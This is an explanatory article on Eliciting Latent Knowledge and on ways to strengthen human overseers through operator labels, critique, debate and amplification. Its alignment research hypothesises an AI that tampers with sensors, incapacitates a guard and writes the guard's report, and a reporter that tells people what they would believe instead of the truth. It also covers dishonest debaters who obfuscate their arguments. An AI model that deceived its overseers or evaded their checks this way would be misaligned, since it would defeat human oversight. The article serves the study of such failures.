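# Strengthening the human overseer to narrow the gap between truthful reporters and human simulators

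## The predictor, the reporter and the overseer

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Knowledge is latent when a system uses it to produce its outputs but the outputs don't show it. Because people supply the training labels and are sometimes wrong, a system can earn a perfect score by learning to report what people would believe instead of what it has learned itself.

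The gap can exist even when the person and the machine have the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a human. The human receives all the data but cannot interpret it, while the drone's software may have good estimates of the size and distance of everything nearby.

### The SmartVault

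Christiano and colleagues based their report on an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has so many sensors and actuators (the parts that move, lock and open things) that its owners don't know how to operate them all against a skilled thief, so an AI does it. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes in what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People watch forecast videos and rate them, without needing to follow the actions themselves. A second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then runs through many candidate sequences, and the vault executes the one whose forecast the second model rates best.

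This is very convenient but unreliable, because the system can produce a good video by keeping the diamond safe, swapping in a fake, or feeding the camera a picture of a diamond. If the action sequence is too complicated for anyone to follow, the ratings will not reflect which of these happened. Christiano told an earlier version of this story, with more technical detail, in his post *My research methodology*. In that version, the system sets some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole people can't recognise, and sends an innocuous-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. He thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain.

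"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favours installing more cameras but not depending on them, because extra sensors may stop helping once the plans get sophisticated enough, and the owners would be in a permanent arms race with their own security system. A guard who walks over to check is another sensor. In the report's most worrying case, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

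To correctly predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense, it "knows" about the tampering. The proposal is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation and train it to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The overseer is the person or team whose judgements supply the reporter's training labels. If the reporter answers "no", the overseer can reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

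Research on language models gives some support to the premise that models have knowledge to elicit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the ELK framing to current models and cites earlier findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that simple probes of a model's internal activity recover truth-related information that nobody labelled. Both findings involve simpler cases than a faked diamond.

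### Two models of one room

When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Reasoning about such a map on paper requires some assumption about the form of the two models, and the report assumes that both are Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives the probability of its values given the values of the variables pointing to it. Together the rules assign a probability to every combination of the variables' values, so someone who observes a few variables can work out how likely each value of the others is. This is called inference.

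The predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions, the second part of the video, and many things in between, which might be as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, infers probabilities for everything else, and outputs what it infers for the second part. If it forecasts a safe-looking diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must be represented somewhere in the inferred values.

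The overseer has a different net, with nodes for familiar things like diamonds and robbers. When labelling training data, the overseer sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers what happened, and reads the answer to the question off the relevant nodes.

The authors acknowledge that nobody believes a trained neural network is literally one big Bayes net. They argue that real networks plausibly do something similar for some parts of the world some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method that fails on a tidy predictor to succeed on a messy one. *My research methodology* adds that Christiano had not seen any alignment scheme that works because the model is complicated. This seems a fair defence of using Bayes nets to find counterexamples, but it gives no reason to think that real networks will fail in the particular way the counterexamples describe.

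### What the two reporters do

The reporter people want is the direct translator. For each concept in the overseer's net, it applies a function that computes the concept's value from the predictor's inferred nodes. It then answers the question using the concepts the overseer would have consulted. Suppose the overseer has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has only a node for each point in space, recording what is there. The function searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the overseer's values matches its location. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general account of what these functions should be, or even why they should exist. They rely on cases like this one, where the right function is clear.

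People fear a reporter called the human simulator. It ignores nearly everything the predictor has inferred and uses only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part. It runs the overseer's inference on these to work out what the overseer would conclude after watching, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

Let *b* be the first part of the video, *a* the actions and *v* the predicted second part. The direct translator reports Pₚ(diamond in room | *b*, *a*), a probability from the predictor's net, where the translation function computes "diamond in room". The human simulator reports Pₕ(diamond in room | *b*, *a*, *v*), a probability from the overseer's net.

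| What happens | The predictor's nodes | The predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal | In the room | In the room |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | Diamond in robber's pack | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone |
| A robber loops old footage into the camera, then takes the diamond | Diamond in robber's pack, camera showing old footage | Diamond on pedestal | Gone | In the room |
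| A robber uses a trick that the predictor misses too | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal | In the room | In the room |

The answers in the third row can be far apart. Suppose the overseer thinks that a theft happens on 1 night in 100, and that 99 in 100 thefts leave a visible sign. After a clean video, the overseer's probability of a theft falls to (0.01 × 0.01) ÷ (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99), or about 1 in 10,000. The human simulator therefore reports a 99.99% probability that the diamond is in the room. If the predictor's net gives a theft a 98% probability, the direct translator reports a 2% probability that the diamond is there. The answers differ this much even though the overseer reasons correctly from what they know.

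In the last row both reporters are wrong, but the direct translator is still honest, which is what ELK requires. Friedl and colleagues define honesty as giving the answer that is most probable on the system's own model of the world. Nobody can train a reporter to pass on what the predictor has failed to work out. The situations that matter are disagreement cases, in which the direct translator and a given human simulator answer differently, as in the third row.

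### Why easy questions leave a tie

The baseline strategy, which most people would try first, is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope that it also answers hard ones truthfully. During training, a weak AI operates the vault, so the overseer can follow everything that happens and any attempt at tampering is clumsy and obvious. The overseer labels only what they are sure of.

There is some reason for this hope, since the predictor already had to understand the situation to make its forecast, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote that, as far as he could tell, a large fraction of people who are optimistic about alignment expect to find some strategy that gets smart enough models to generalize this way. He had mostly avoided the strategy because he feared that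 training would find the other policy.

The table shows the reason for this fear. A training set of easy questions consists entirely of rows one and two. The direct translator gets these right by reporting what happened, and the human simulator gets them right by reproducing the overseer's answers, which are correct in both rows. Their answers match on every training example, so they have the same loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce). Which one training produces therefore depends on the inductive bias of the training procedure, its tendency to pick one model over another that fits equally well, and no one has shown that this bias favours the direct translator. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistakes. If training does produce the human simulator, the exercise has achieved nothing, because the search can again pick plans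 that fool the camera and the reporter will give the same answers as a fooled overseer.

Friedl and colleagues have since formalized the tie as a theorem. In their example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of them accurate. "Predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" are both optimal on that training data, but they give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in situations outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

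The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, and only for strategies that are indifferent in this sense, so it would not apply to a procedure with a reliable bias towards honesty. The proof does not show how often real training goes wrong. It also assumes that developers and agent share one set of variables, so it does not cover ontology mismatch, where the predictor's variables do not line up with human concepts.

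### The standard a solution has to meet

The search for a better strategy than the baseline is set up as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may argue that the scenario is incoherent, but if that argument fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The baseline failed in the round described above because it could produce the human simulator.

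*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* allows the breaker to use any counterexample, no matter how improbable. In *My research methodology*, Christiano asks for a slightly softer standard, a plausible failure story, but he counts a story as plausible if he sees no contradiction between it and what he knows about the world. ARC justifies such a strict standard by arguing that a method that works on human-level systems may break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. Working on paper is also fast, because thinking of one way a method could fail is much easier than finding out how it behaves in practice.

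A drawback of the game is that it rules out methods that might work well on the systems people actually build. When the breaker wins, the strategy lacks a guarantee, but it could still work in practice. In 2021, Christiano gave about even odds that a worst-case solution exists.

A solution must also be competitive, meaning that training may take only slightly more computation than training the same predictor with no safety method, and the finished system must run about as fast and forecast about as well. Without this requirement, ELK would have easy solutions, such as refusing to run any plan that people have not fully understood. The worry is that if powerful predictors with incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them, and a safe version that needs far more computation will go unused. The ELK report leaves open how much extra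 computation is tolerable. *My research methodology* says that it matters a lot whether an aligned system needs 1.01 times or 101 times as much, and that only measurement can settle which.

The breaker's counterexample counts only if the reporter gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a question the model understands, about something the model has evidently worked out. "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies if a thief has quickly swapped the diamond for a fake and run off with it, but not if someone has replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because people themselves would disagree about the answer. The authors call the problem with this restriction the narrow version.

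Narrow answers leave a lot out. Suppose that tiny machines in Bob's brain nudge him into saying "7" when Alice asks him for a random number. A reporter that attributes his choice to chance passes, because people already had no better explanation for such choices. But if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts and makes him say that the capital of France is Paris, a reporter that answers "he learned it in school" fails.

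Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. They hope that if people can reliably find out whether they are alive, healthy and unharmed in a predicted future, they can leave the difficult questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves. Christiano and colleagues also started with the narrow version because every method they had looked at failed even that version.

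### Making the overseer right more often

The baseline fails because the overseer cannot label disagreement cases correctly, so its training set contains none. When the predictor has the facts right, those cases exist only where the overseer is mistaken. One response is to make the overseer wrong less often. The labels could come from whoever planned the trick, from an overseer with AI assistants that explain what is happening, or from one who has adopted the best predictive model of the world available. Each hidden theft that a better-informed overseer labels correctly becomes a training example that the direct translator answers correctly and a simulator of the original, uninformed overseer gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues worked through all three ideas on paper in 2021 and found a counterexample to each. Against the first two, the breaker proposed a new bad reporter. Against the third,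 the breaker pointed out that the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so it would be unclear how an overseer could use it to label anything beyond the video itself.

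## What better labels change in the reporter's training

Suppose a training set has 10,000 yes-or-no questions about what happened in the vault, and the predictor has computed the right answer to every one. Working alone, the overseer labels 300 of them incorrectly. With help, the overseer corrects 295 of those labels, leaving 5 wrong. The table shows each reporter's loss, which is the number of labels it fails to match.

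| Reporter | Labels from the unaided overseer | Labels from the aided overseer | Aided labels without the 5 wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 300 | 5 | 0 |
| Simulator of the unaided overseer | 0 | 295 | 295 |
| Simulator of the aided overseer | 295 | 0 | 0 |

With the unaided overseer's labels, training penalizes the truthful reporter for 300 correct answers. With the aided overseer's labels, it penalizes the truthful reporter for only 5 answers and the simulator of the unaided overseer for 295. A training procedure would need a very strong bias towards that simulator to select it anyway.

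The problem is the simulator of the strengthened overseer, in the bottom row. It works out what the overseer would conclude with all the knowledge the help gave, so it repeats the 5 remaining mistakes and fits the labels perfectly. If the trainers find and drop those 5 questions, the direct translator only ties with the simulator, which is where the baseline strategy began. Correcting the 5 labels also leaves a tie, because whoever corrects them becomes the new overseer, and a simulator of that person matches the corrected labels.

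More careful labelling cannot guarantee an honest reporter, because the theorem of Friedl and colleagues already assumes that every training label is correct. They accept that developers can use better tools to observe hidden facts. For example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly seen the planet until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

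The help still reduces the number of questions on which the worst surviving reporter misleads people, from 300 to 5 in the example. It may also make that reporter harder to learn, since imitating a well-informed overseer takes more knowledge than imitating an ignorant one. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) review of 197 proposals from a public contest, discusses this possibility in response to entrants who wanted AI assistants to improve the labels. ARC had always meant "human simulator" to include a model of people at the end of a long process in which each AI helps them train the next. Such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to find, or it might answer every question correctly, but ARC's position is that someone would have to show this.

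### Labels from the person who planned the trick

The simplest way to get better labels is to ask someone who already knows what happened. In the first strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider, a trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool observers. Afterwards the operator labels the result, and the trainers ignore what the observers thought.

An operator can hide tampering from observers who are just as clever. Suppose a person who searched could find 100 software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. An observer, shown the video and the full list of actions, thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. If the observer's three ideas are a random draw from the 100, they include the right one only 3% of the time. The operator doesn't have to guess, having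 chosen the vulnerability before planning the actions. Encryption is an extreme case of the same advantage. A person can encrypt a message in moments, while an equally intelligent person might need an astronomically long time to recover it.

The operator's labels defeat the simple human simulator, which reproduces the observer's inference. It answers that the diamond is safe whenever the observer would have missed the trick, and the operator's label marks that answer wrong. The direct translator gets these questions right as long as the predictor models the trick correctly. Occasionally the operator will think of a trick that the predictor also fails to model, and then the direct translator is marked wrong too.

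The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that still uses only human concepts but does much more inference with them. The operator devised the trick using the same model of the world that the observer has, so the observer would understand it if the operator explained it. A reporter that used this shared model to check the video and actions against all 100 vulnerabilities would find number 9. Perfect inference would generally take too much computation, so the breaker settles for a reporter that makes the best inferences it can.

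Christiano and colleagues argue that this reporter need not make any mistakes that the direct translator avoids. If the predictor correctly forecasts a clean video after the operator has hacked the camera, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter with comparable powers of inference can identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. Neither case produces a training example that favours the direct translator. They admit that the argument skips some subtleties, mainly that searching through vulnerabilities takes computation, which the direct translator might avoid by reading the answer from the predictor. This gives some hope that a penalty on computation could separate the two.

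The difference appears once the AI makes its own plans. It might use physics that no human has learned, exploiting a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The human picture of the world doesn't include this vulnerability, so the best possible inference within that picture is that the diamond is safe, whereas the direct translator reports the theft.

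The operator's labels may not cover such attacks, because a person could find the transistor trick only by accident and would then be as surprised as anyone watching. A reporter that has learned to predict the operator's labels might therefore predict the label of a surprised operator, who sees nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues mention a worse possibility, that a clever reporter might explain such an unlikely plan by inferring that someone has killed the operator and a smarter AI is now choosing the actions.

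The operator strategy therefore corrects mistakes that come from failing to think of something, but not those that come from lacking the concepts. It still seems well worth using in practice, because it takes few resources and much real deception relies on people failing to think of something. Developers could also pool labels from many operators with different expertise, though these labels would still cover only tricks that some person could devise.

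### Training on a series of improving overseers

Several contest entrants proposed training the reporter on many overseers of increasing quality, in case it could learn to simulate any single one. The Alignment Research Center writes H(n) for the nth overseer in a series whose judgements eventually become correct. People collect labels from H(1) up to H(N), the best overseer available, and hope that the reporter generalizes from the series to the truth.

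The reporter could instead generalize to simulating H(M), an overseer somewhat better than any in the training data who still misses some tampering. If simulating H(M) is simpler and faster than translating directly, nothing in the training selects for the direct translator.

One refinement is to tag each label with the number of the overseer who gave it. The reporter then has to reproduce the early overseers' mistakes when the number is low, so it can't answer as H(M) every time. At the end, people ask for answers tagged with a very high number. ARC objects that the simplest way to do well on tagged data is to model how people produced the labels, given the tag. If the project only ever had 20 overseers, the most likely explanation for a label tagged 1,000,000 is a typing error, and the reporter may answer as if it were one.

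*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports a small experiment close to this proposal. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for pointing that out and a reward of *s* for agreeing, where *s* was the evaluator's suggestibility. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level not used in training. Averaged over nine runs, the rate of wrongful agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions and 47.6% for models given shuffled descriptions. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, but in the other three it stayed about as sycophantic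 as the original model.

This shows that a model can sometimes extrapolate to a stricter evaluator than any it trained with. But the task was easier than ARC's counterexample, because the honest answer already earned more reward whenever *s* was below 1, which was about half of the training range. The experiment also cannot distinguish a model that has become truthful from one that imitates a strict evaluator, because a completely unsuggestible evaluator of one-digit sums is always right. A test that could tell them apart would use evaluators who all share some blind spot and check the model's answers about it.

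### Are mistaken labels the core of the problem?

The discussion so far treats the tie as the main difficulty, but some writers put more weight on the 5 mistakes that remain. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagined teaching an AI what a strawberry is. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever they see a strawberry there. Pressing the button is meant to indicate a strawberry, but it is the last step in a causal chain that runs from the strawberry through the second person's eyes, judgement and hand.

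A concept from late in the chain fits the labels better than one from early in it. "Whatever makes this person press the button" covers both real strawberries and convincing plastic ones. Yudkowsky adds a case in which the second person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. No fact about strawberries explains that label, so the most accurate predictor has to learn that banana peels on the control-room floor make a button press more likely. He concluded that for a sufficiently intelligent system, the best classifier of the labels "will always pass through" the person pressing the button.

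The banana peel example is slightly misleading because it makes the mistakes sound like accidents. If the 5 wrong labels in the table were patternless slips, a simulator of the overseer's reasoning would miss all 5, just as the direct translator would. The simulator gains only from mistakes that follow a pattern. If one blind spot caused all 5, for example, the simulator could predict every one of them. *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, makes the stronger claim that human raters' errors do follow patterns, and that these are regular enough, and short enough to describe, for a learner to pick them up.

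Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this, but they still chose to work on the tie first, for several reasons. They see many promising ways to remove or tolerate mistakes, and fewer ways to change which of two equally good reporters training produces. Perfect labels would not break the tie, since a simulator fits those too. If someone found a training procedure that produced the direct translator with perfect labels, it would still do so with a few wrong ones. The number of wrong labels it could tolerate is its margin of error, and until researchers know that margin, they can't say whether 5 mistakes in 10,000 is too many.

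This reply seems right about the order of the work, since the table shows that clean labels only take the direct translator from losing to the human simulator to tying with it. The reply is less convincing as reassurance, because the promising ways to deal with mistakes are mostly still proposals. Yudkowsky and ARC are also closer than they look. Yudkowsky was talking about the limit of advanced intelligence, and he thought the problem might be navigable with machine learning. For instance, an algorithm might detect when its concept of a strawberry starts to contain a model of the person pressing the button. This proposal aims to change which concept the system learns, and ARC wants to work on that too.

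### Getting the mistakes out

The first remedy in the ELK report is to stop training the reporter to copy the overseer exactly. The trainers generate an alternative to each answer and penalize the reporter only if the overseer is sure that the alternative is better. An honest reporter therefore no longer loses points for failing to match the overseer's arbitrary guesses.

The rule is hard to apply to probabilities. If a reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it stayed, nobody can be certain that 90% would have been a better answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by sampling many specific futures from the predictor. The reporter then gives a definite answer about each, and the trainers count the answers to estimate a probability.

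Penalizing only confident mistakes leaves the cases where the overseer is both confident and wrong. To address these cases, they propose training an AI critic to point out ways in which the overseer's answer could be mistaken. The overseer can often withhold judgement without harm, provided that enough confident answers remain. To continue the made-up example, suppose that the critic leads the aided overseer to withhold judgement on 500 questions, including all 5 that the overseer had wrong and 95 of the 295 that the help had corrected. On the remaining 9,500, the direct translator and the simulator of the aided overseer make no mistakes, while the simulator of the unaided overseer makes 200. The trainers lose some evidence against the simulator of the unaided overseer, but they still have plenty.

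Christiano and colleagues think this job should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what people will believe about it. They worry that a sufficiently clever critic could make people doubt anything, and hope that methods like debate or amplification would keep it honest. Another limit is that people will accept a caveat only if they can see why it matters, so the mistakes most likely to survive depend on something the overseer cannot understand even when told.

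Another option is to train the reporter on less data. If it can learn from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will probably leave the training set free of errors. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of having no errors is about 90%. But methods that speed up learning may favour the human simulator. Letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor would speed up learning, but the predictor already contains a model of how people think, and the reporter could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues also expect the hardest cases to need a lot of data, because the direct translator is complicated in those cases.

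With a billion examples, the tolerable error rate might be around 1 in a billion. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that enough care and paranoia could achieve this for a single label, but that applying that much care to every label might be too expensive. It proposes finding the few labels that matter most. If a handful of mistakes determines whether the reporter learns the direct translator or the simulator, those examples should have an unusually large effect on its answers in cases where the two disagree. The trainers would set some of these cases aside and use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changes a model's behaviour, to trace the reporter's answers back to the responsible labels. They could then discard those labels or recheck them much more carefully.

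This works only if training already favors the direct translator and a few bad labels are all that prevent the reporter from learning it. If training favors neither reporter, or favors the simulator, the failure can't be traced to a few bad labels.

### Why a low error rate does not protect against a planner

An overseer who is right 99.95% of the time would be reliable on a random sample of questions. But the vault's AI searches for a plan that gets a good rating, and a plan that fools the overseer gets the same rating as a plan that works.

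Suppose that 0.05% of plans fool the aided overseer, and that the search draws 10,000 plans independently. The chance that none of them fools the overseer is 0.9995 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.7%, so the search has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that does. Real plans are not independent, and if most of them are variations on a few ideas, the chance could be much lower. A search that improves its candidates could raise it.

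A search can choose deceptive plans far more often than it comes across them. Let *f* be the share of plans that fool the overseer and *g* the share that keep the diamond safe. If the search picks at random among the plans that the overseer approves, it picks a deceptive one with probability *f* ÷ (*f* + *g*). With *f* at 0.05%, this is about 1% when 1 plan in 20 works, 50% when 1 in 2,000 does, and 91% when 1 in 20,000 does. As the task gets harder, a larger share of the approved plans are deceptive, even though the overseer's error rate across all plans has not changed. The problem gets worse if the search picks the plan with the highest rating, since a staged video can look better than a real one.

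Christiano and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. The vault has a 1% chance of doing so and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the diamond still looks safe after it is stolen. A person who judged by the video would be wrong in only 1% of all cases, but in half of the 2% where the diamond looks safe.

MIRI concludes that a reward signal from people is not reliable evidence that an action was good, because deceiving or replacing those people is another way to get a high reward. Adding a reporter helps only if it doesn't share the overseer's blind spots. The simulator of the strengthened overseer shares all of them, so it approves every plan that would fool the overseer. The direct translator exposes those plans whenever the predictor has correctly predicted their effects, so the search can exploit only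 the predictor's own mistakes.

The remedies for mistaken labels don't carry over easily to this setting. An overseer who is unsure about a training question can skip it and lose one label out of thousands, but an overseer who is unsure about a plan has to reject it. If the most effective plans are the ones that people find hardest to follow, a cautious overseer will reject most of what makes the AI useful. The alternative is to make the overseer much more reliable. For a search over 10,000 independent plans to have less than a 1% chance of including a deceptive one, the share of plans that fool the overseer would have to fall from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in a million. For a search ten times as large, that share would have to be ten times smaller still.

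## How AI assistants could help the overseer understand more

Operators' labels miss attacks that rely on physics nobody has learned, so Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants teach people that physics. The assistants would speed up all the ways people learn about the world, such as studying, weighing arguments and running experiments. A person who learned from them how to corrupt the camera's memory could then operate the vault, use the trick on purpose, and label the result as a theft. The direct translator would get this example right, but a reporter limited to the old human concepts would not.

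But the assistants might be as untrustworthy as the AI that runs the vault. If people can't check an explanation of how transistors fail, rewarding the explanations they like will produce explanations that merely sound right. This is a case of scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly when people can't efficiently judge what it does. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the usual approach as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. Critique, debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all attempt this.

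### How the helpers learn

Critique is the simplest method. One model proposes an answer or a plan, and another model, the critic, looks for faults in it. The overseer reads both and checks whether the alleged fault is real. Trainers reward the critic for faults the overseer confirms and penalize the proposer for them. In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how such an exchange might go. A model recommends a plan for its good consequences, and the critic replies that the plan would give the model a lot of power. The overseer rejects the plan if the critic can support this claim, and accepts the plan if the critic can't and the plan otherwise looks good.

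Checking a reported fault is usually easier than finding one, but a criticism can itself be too technical for the overseer to check. One remedy is to have another AI assistant critique it. Li, Xun and colleagues mention in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that developers have already trained models on mathematics this way, with one model critiquing a proof and another critiquing the critique.

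In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and the trainers reward whichever copy the human judge prefers. In the recursive form, a debater supports its answer with several smaller claims, the opponent contests one of them, and the debate moves to that claim. This repeats until the judge can settle the dispute, so the judge sees only one path through the argument. People don't have to judge every debate, because trainers can fit another model to their verdicts and update it as the debates change.

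Christiano's idea of amplification is to train a model to imitate a team. In Barnes's example, a person splits the question of where to go on holiday into smaller ones, such as what flights cost and whether a passport will arrive in time. The first model learns to answer small questions as that person would. The person then answers harder questions by passing the parts to copies of the first model, and a second model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. Repeating this gives each new model a larger team to imitate. If each member above the bottom row asks three questions, the eleventh model imitates a team with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 members in its bottom row. At each step, the person sees only one question and the answers to its parts. The hope is that the whole team's answer will be honest because every member imitates someone trying to answer a small question well.

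In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people judge the results of an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent learns to get high scores from the reward model. When the results are too complicated to judge, people get help from agents they trained earlier in the same way. For example, someone who couldn't evaluate a new design for the vault's camera might rely on one agent to summarize the test results and another to look for security holes. This works only if people could judge those two agents' work, either directly or with still simpler helpers.

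All of these methods depend on breaking a task down until people can evaluate the smallest parts directly. A talk on debate, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, expresses the hope that any system's answer that people rely on will ultimately rest on something a human fully understood. Small steps are supposed to keep the helpers honest because a false conclusion needs at least one false step. If someone is likely to find and check that step, lying will reduce the helper's reward.

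### Was the camera's memory corrupted?

Suppose the video shows the diamond on its pedestal all night, but the plan corrupted the camera's memory through an effect the overseer has never heard of. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can disturb the electric charge in neighboring rows. The overseer asks whether the plan corrupted the memory, and one copy of a model argues "yes" while another argues "no".

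1. The debater for "yes" makes three claims. The plan had the camera repeat a routine self-check almost without pause for a minute, the self-checks changed data in a neighbouring row of memory, and the changed data made the camera show an old picture.
2. The debater for "no" must contest one of these claims. The camera's log shows the self-checks, and its code shows what the changed data would do. So the debater contests the claim that the self-checks changed any data, pointing out that the chip restores the charge in every row every 64 milliseconds.
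3. The debater for "yes" supports this claim with two smaller ones: the self-check reads the row 60,000 times in 64 milliseconds, and 50,000 reads in that time are enough to change the next row.
4. The log confirms the 60,000 reads, so the debater for "no" contests the figure of 50,000.
5. The overseer takes a spare chip of the same type, reads one row 50,000 times in 64 milliseconds, and finds that a bit in the next row has changed. The debater for "yes" wins, and the overseer labels the question "yes".

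The overseer tested one claim about one chip and never had to understand the rest of the plan. But the verdict is good evidence only if the losing debater would have found a weaker claim if there were one. Barnes told Filan that people have no particular reason to trust a single debate between untrained models. The method relies on training over many debates, until debaters are likely to find the fault when an opponent defends a false claim.

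Debates between AI systems also allow a check that debates between people do not. Trainers can save a copy of a debater early in the debate and question it later. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate has moved to, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. If those answers conflict with the debater's later statements, the judge can see the inconsistency.

### What the overseer would have to know

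The overseer learned about the memory chip because the debaters knew about it. Christiano's standard is that an overseer should know everything known by the model it oversees. He called the problem of meeting this standard "informed oversight". To meet it, a person with AI helpers would need a property he called "universality", which means knowing whatever someone could reasonably say the model knows.

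If the overseer met this standard for every plan the vault might carry out, and not just for the training examples, even the human simulator would be harmless, because the overseer would know about every theft in the predictor's forecast. Barnes told Filan that the standard would be enough for safety more generally, because people could catch a model deceiving them and could use for their own purposes anything the model might use for its own. She was less sure that safety requires so much. The standard doesn't cover what the model doesn't know, so it wouldn't stop a robot from walking off a cliff if the robot had never learned what cliffs are.

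Barnes doubted that debate could convey everything a model knows. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training data. To check this in a debate, people would have to go back through the data, and they can't do that every time the question comes up. The vault's predictor might know about the memory chip in this way, having learned that certain patterns of self-checks come before certain pictures but not why.

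### When neither debater can find the flaw

Debate can fail even when an argument breaks down into small steps. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described one such failure, the obfuscated arguments problem, after experiments in which people who knew a lot of physics debated in front of judges who knew little. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that must contain a mistake, but neither debater can find it.

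*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and supports this by dividing the numbers between 1 and that number into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which.

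In the vault, the debater for "no" might divide the camera's memory into 1,024 blocks and claim that each one is intact. Suppose the honest debater can tell from the camera's behaviour that one block has changed, but not which one. If it contested a block at random, it would expose the false claim in only 1 debate out of 1,024. The judge can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater could use the same reply against any long, true argument. Training would therefore reward dishonest debaters for making their arguments hard to search.

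Amplification has the same weakness, since a model can split a question into parts that nobody on the team can answer. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate that avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win without an unreasonable amount of computation. But this gives up the main attraction of recursive debate, which is that nobody has to write out most of the argument.

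### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate is still recursive, but it makes the honest opponent's job easier. One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true and doesn't have to find the false part.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer to the question is "yes".
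2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance determines what it implies for the current claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
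5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim. The stakes rise each round, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the random draw.

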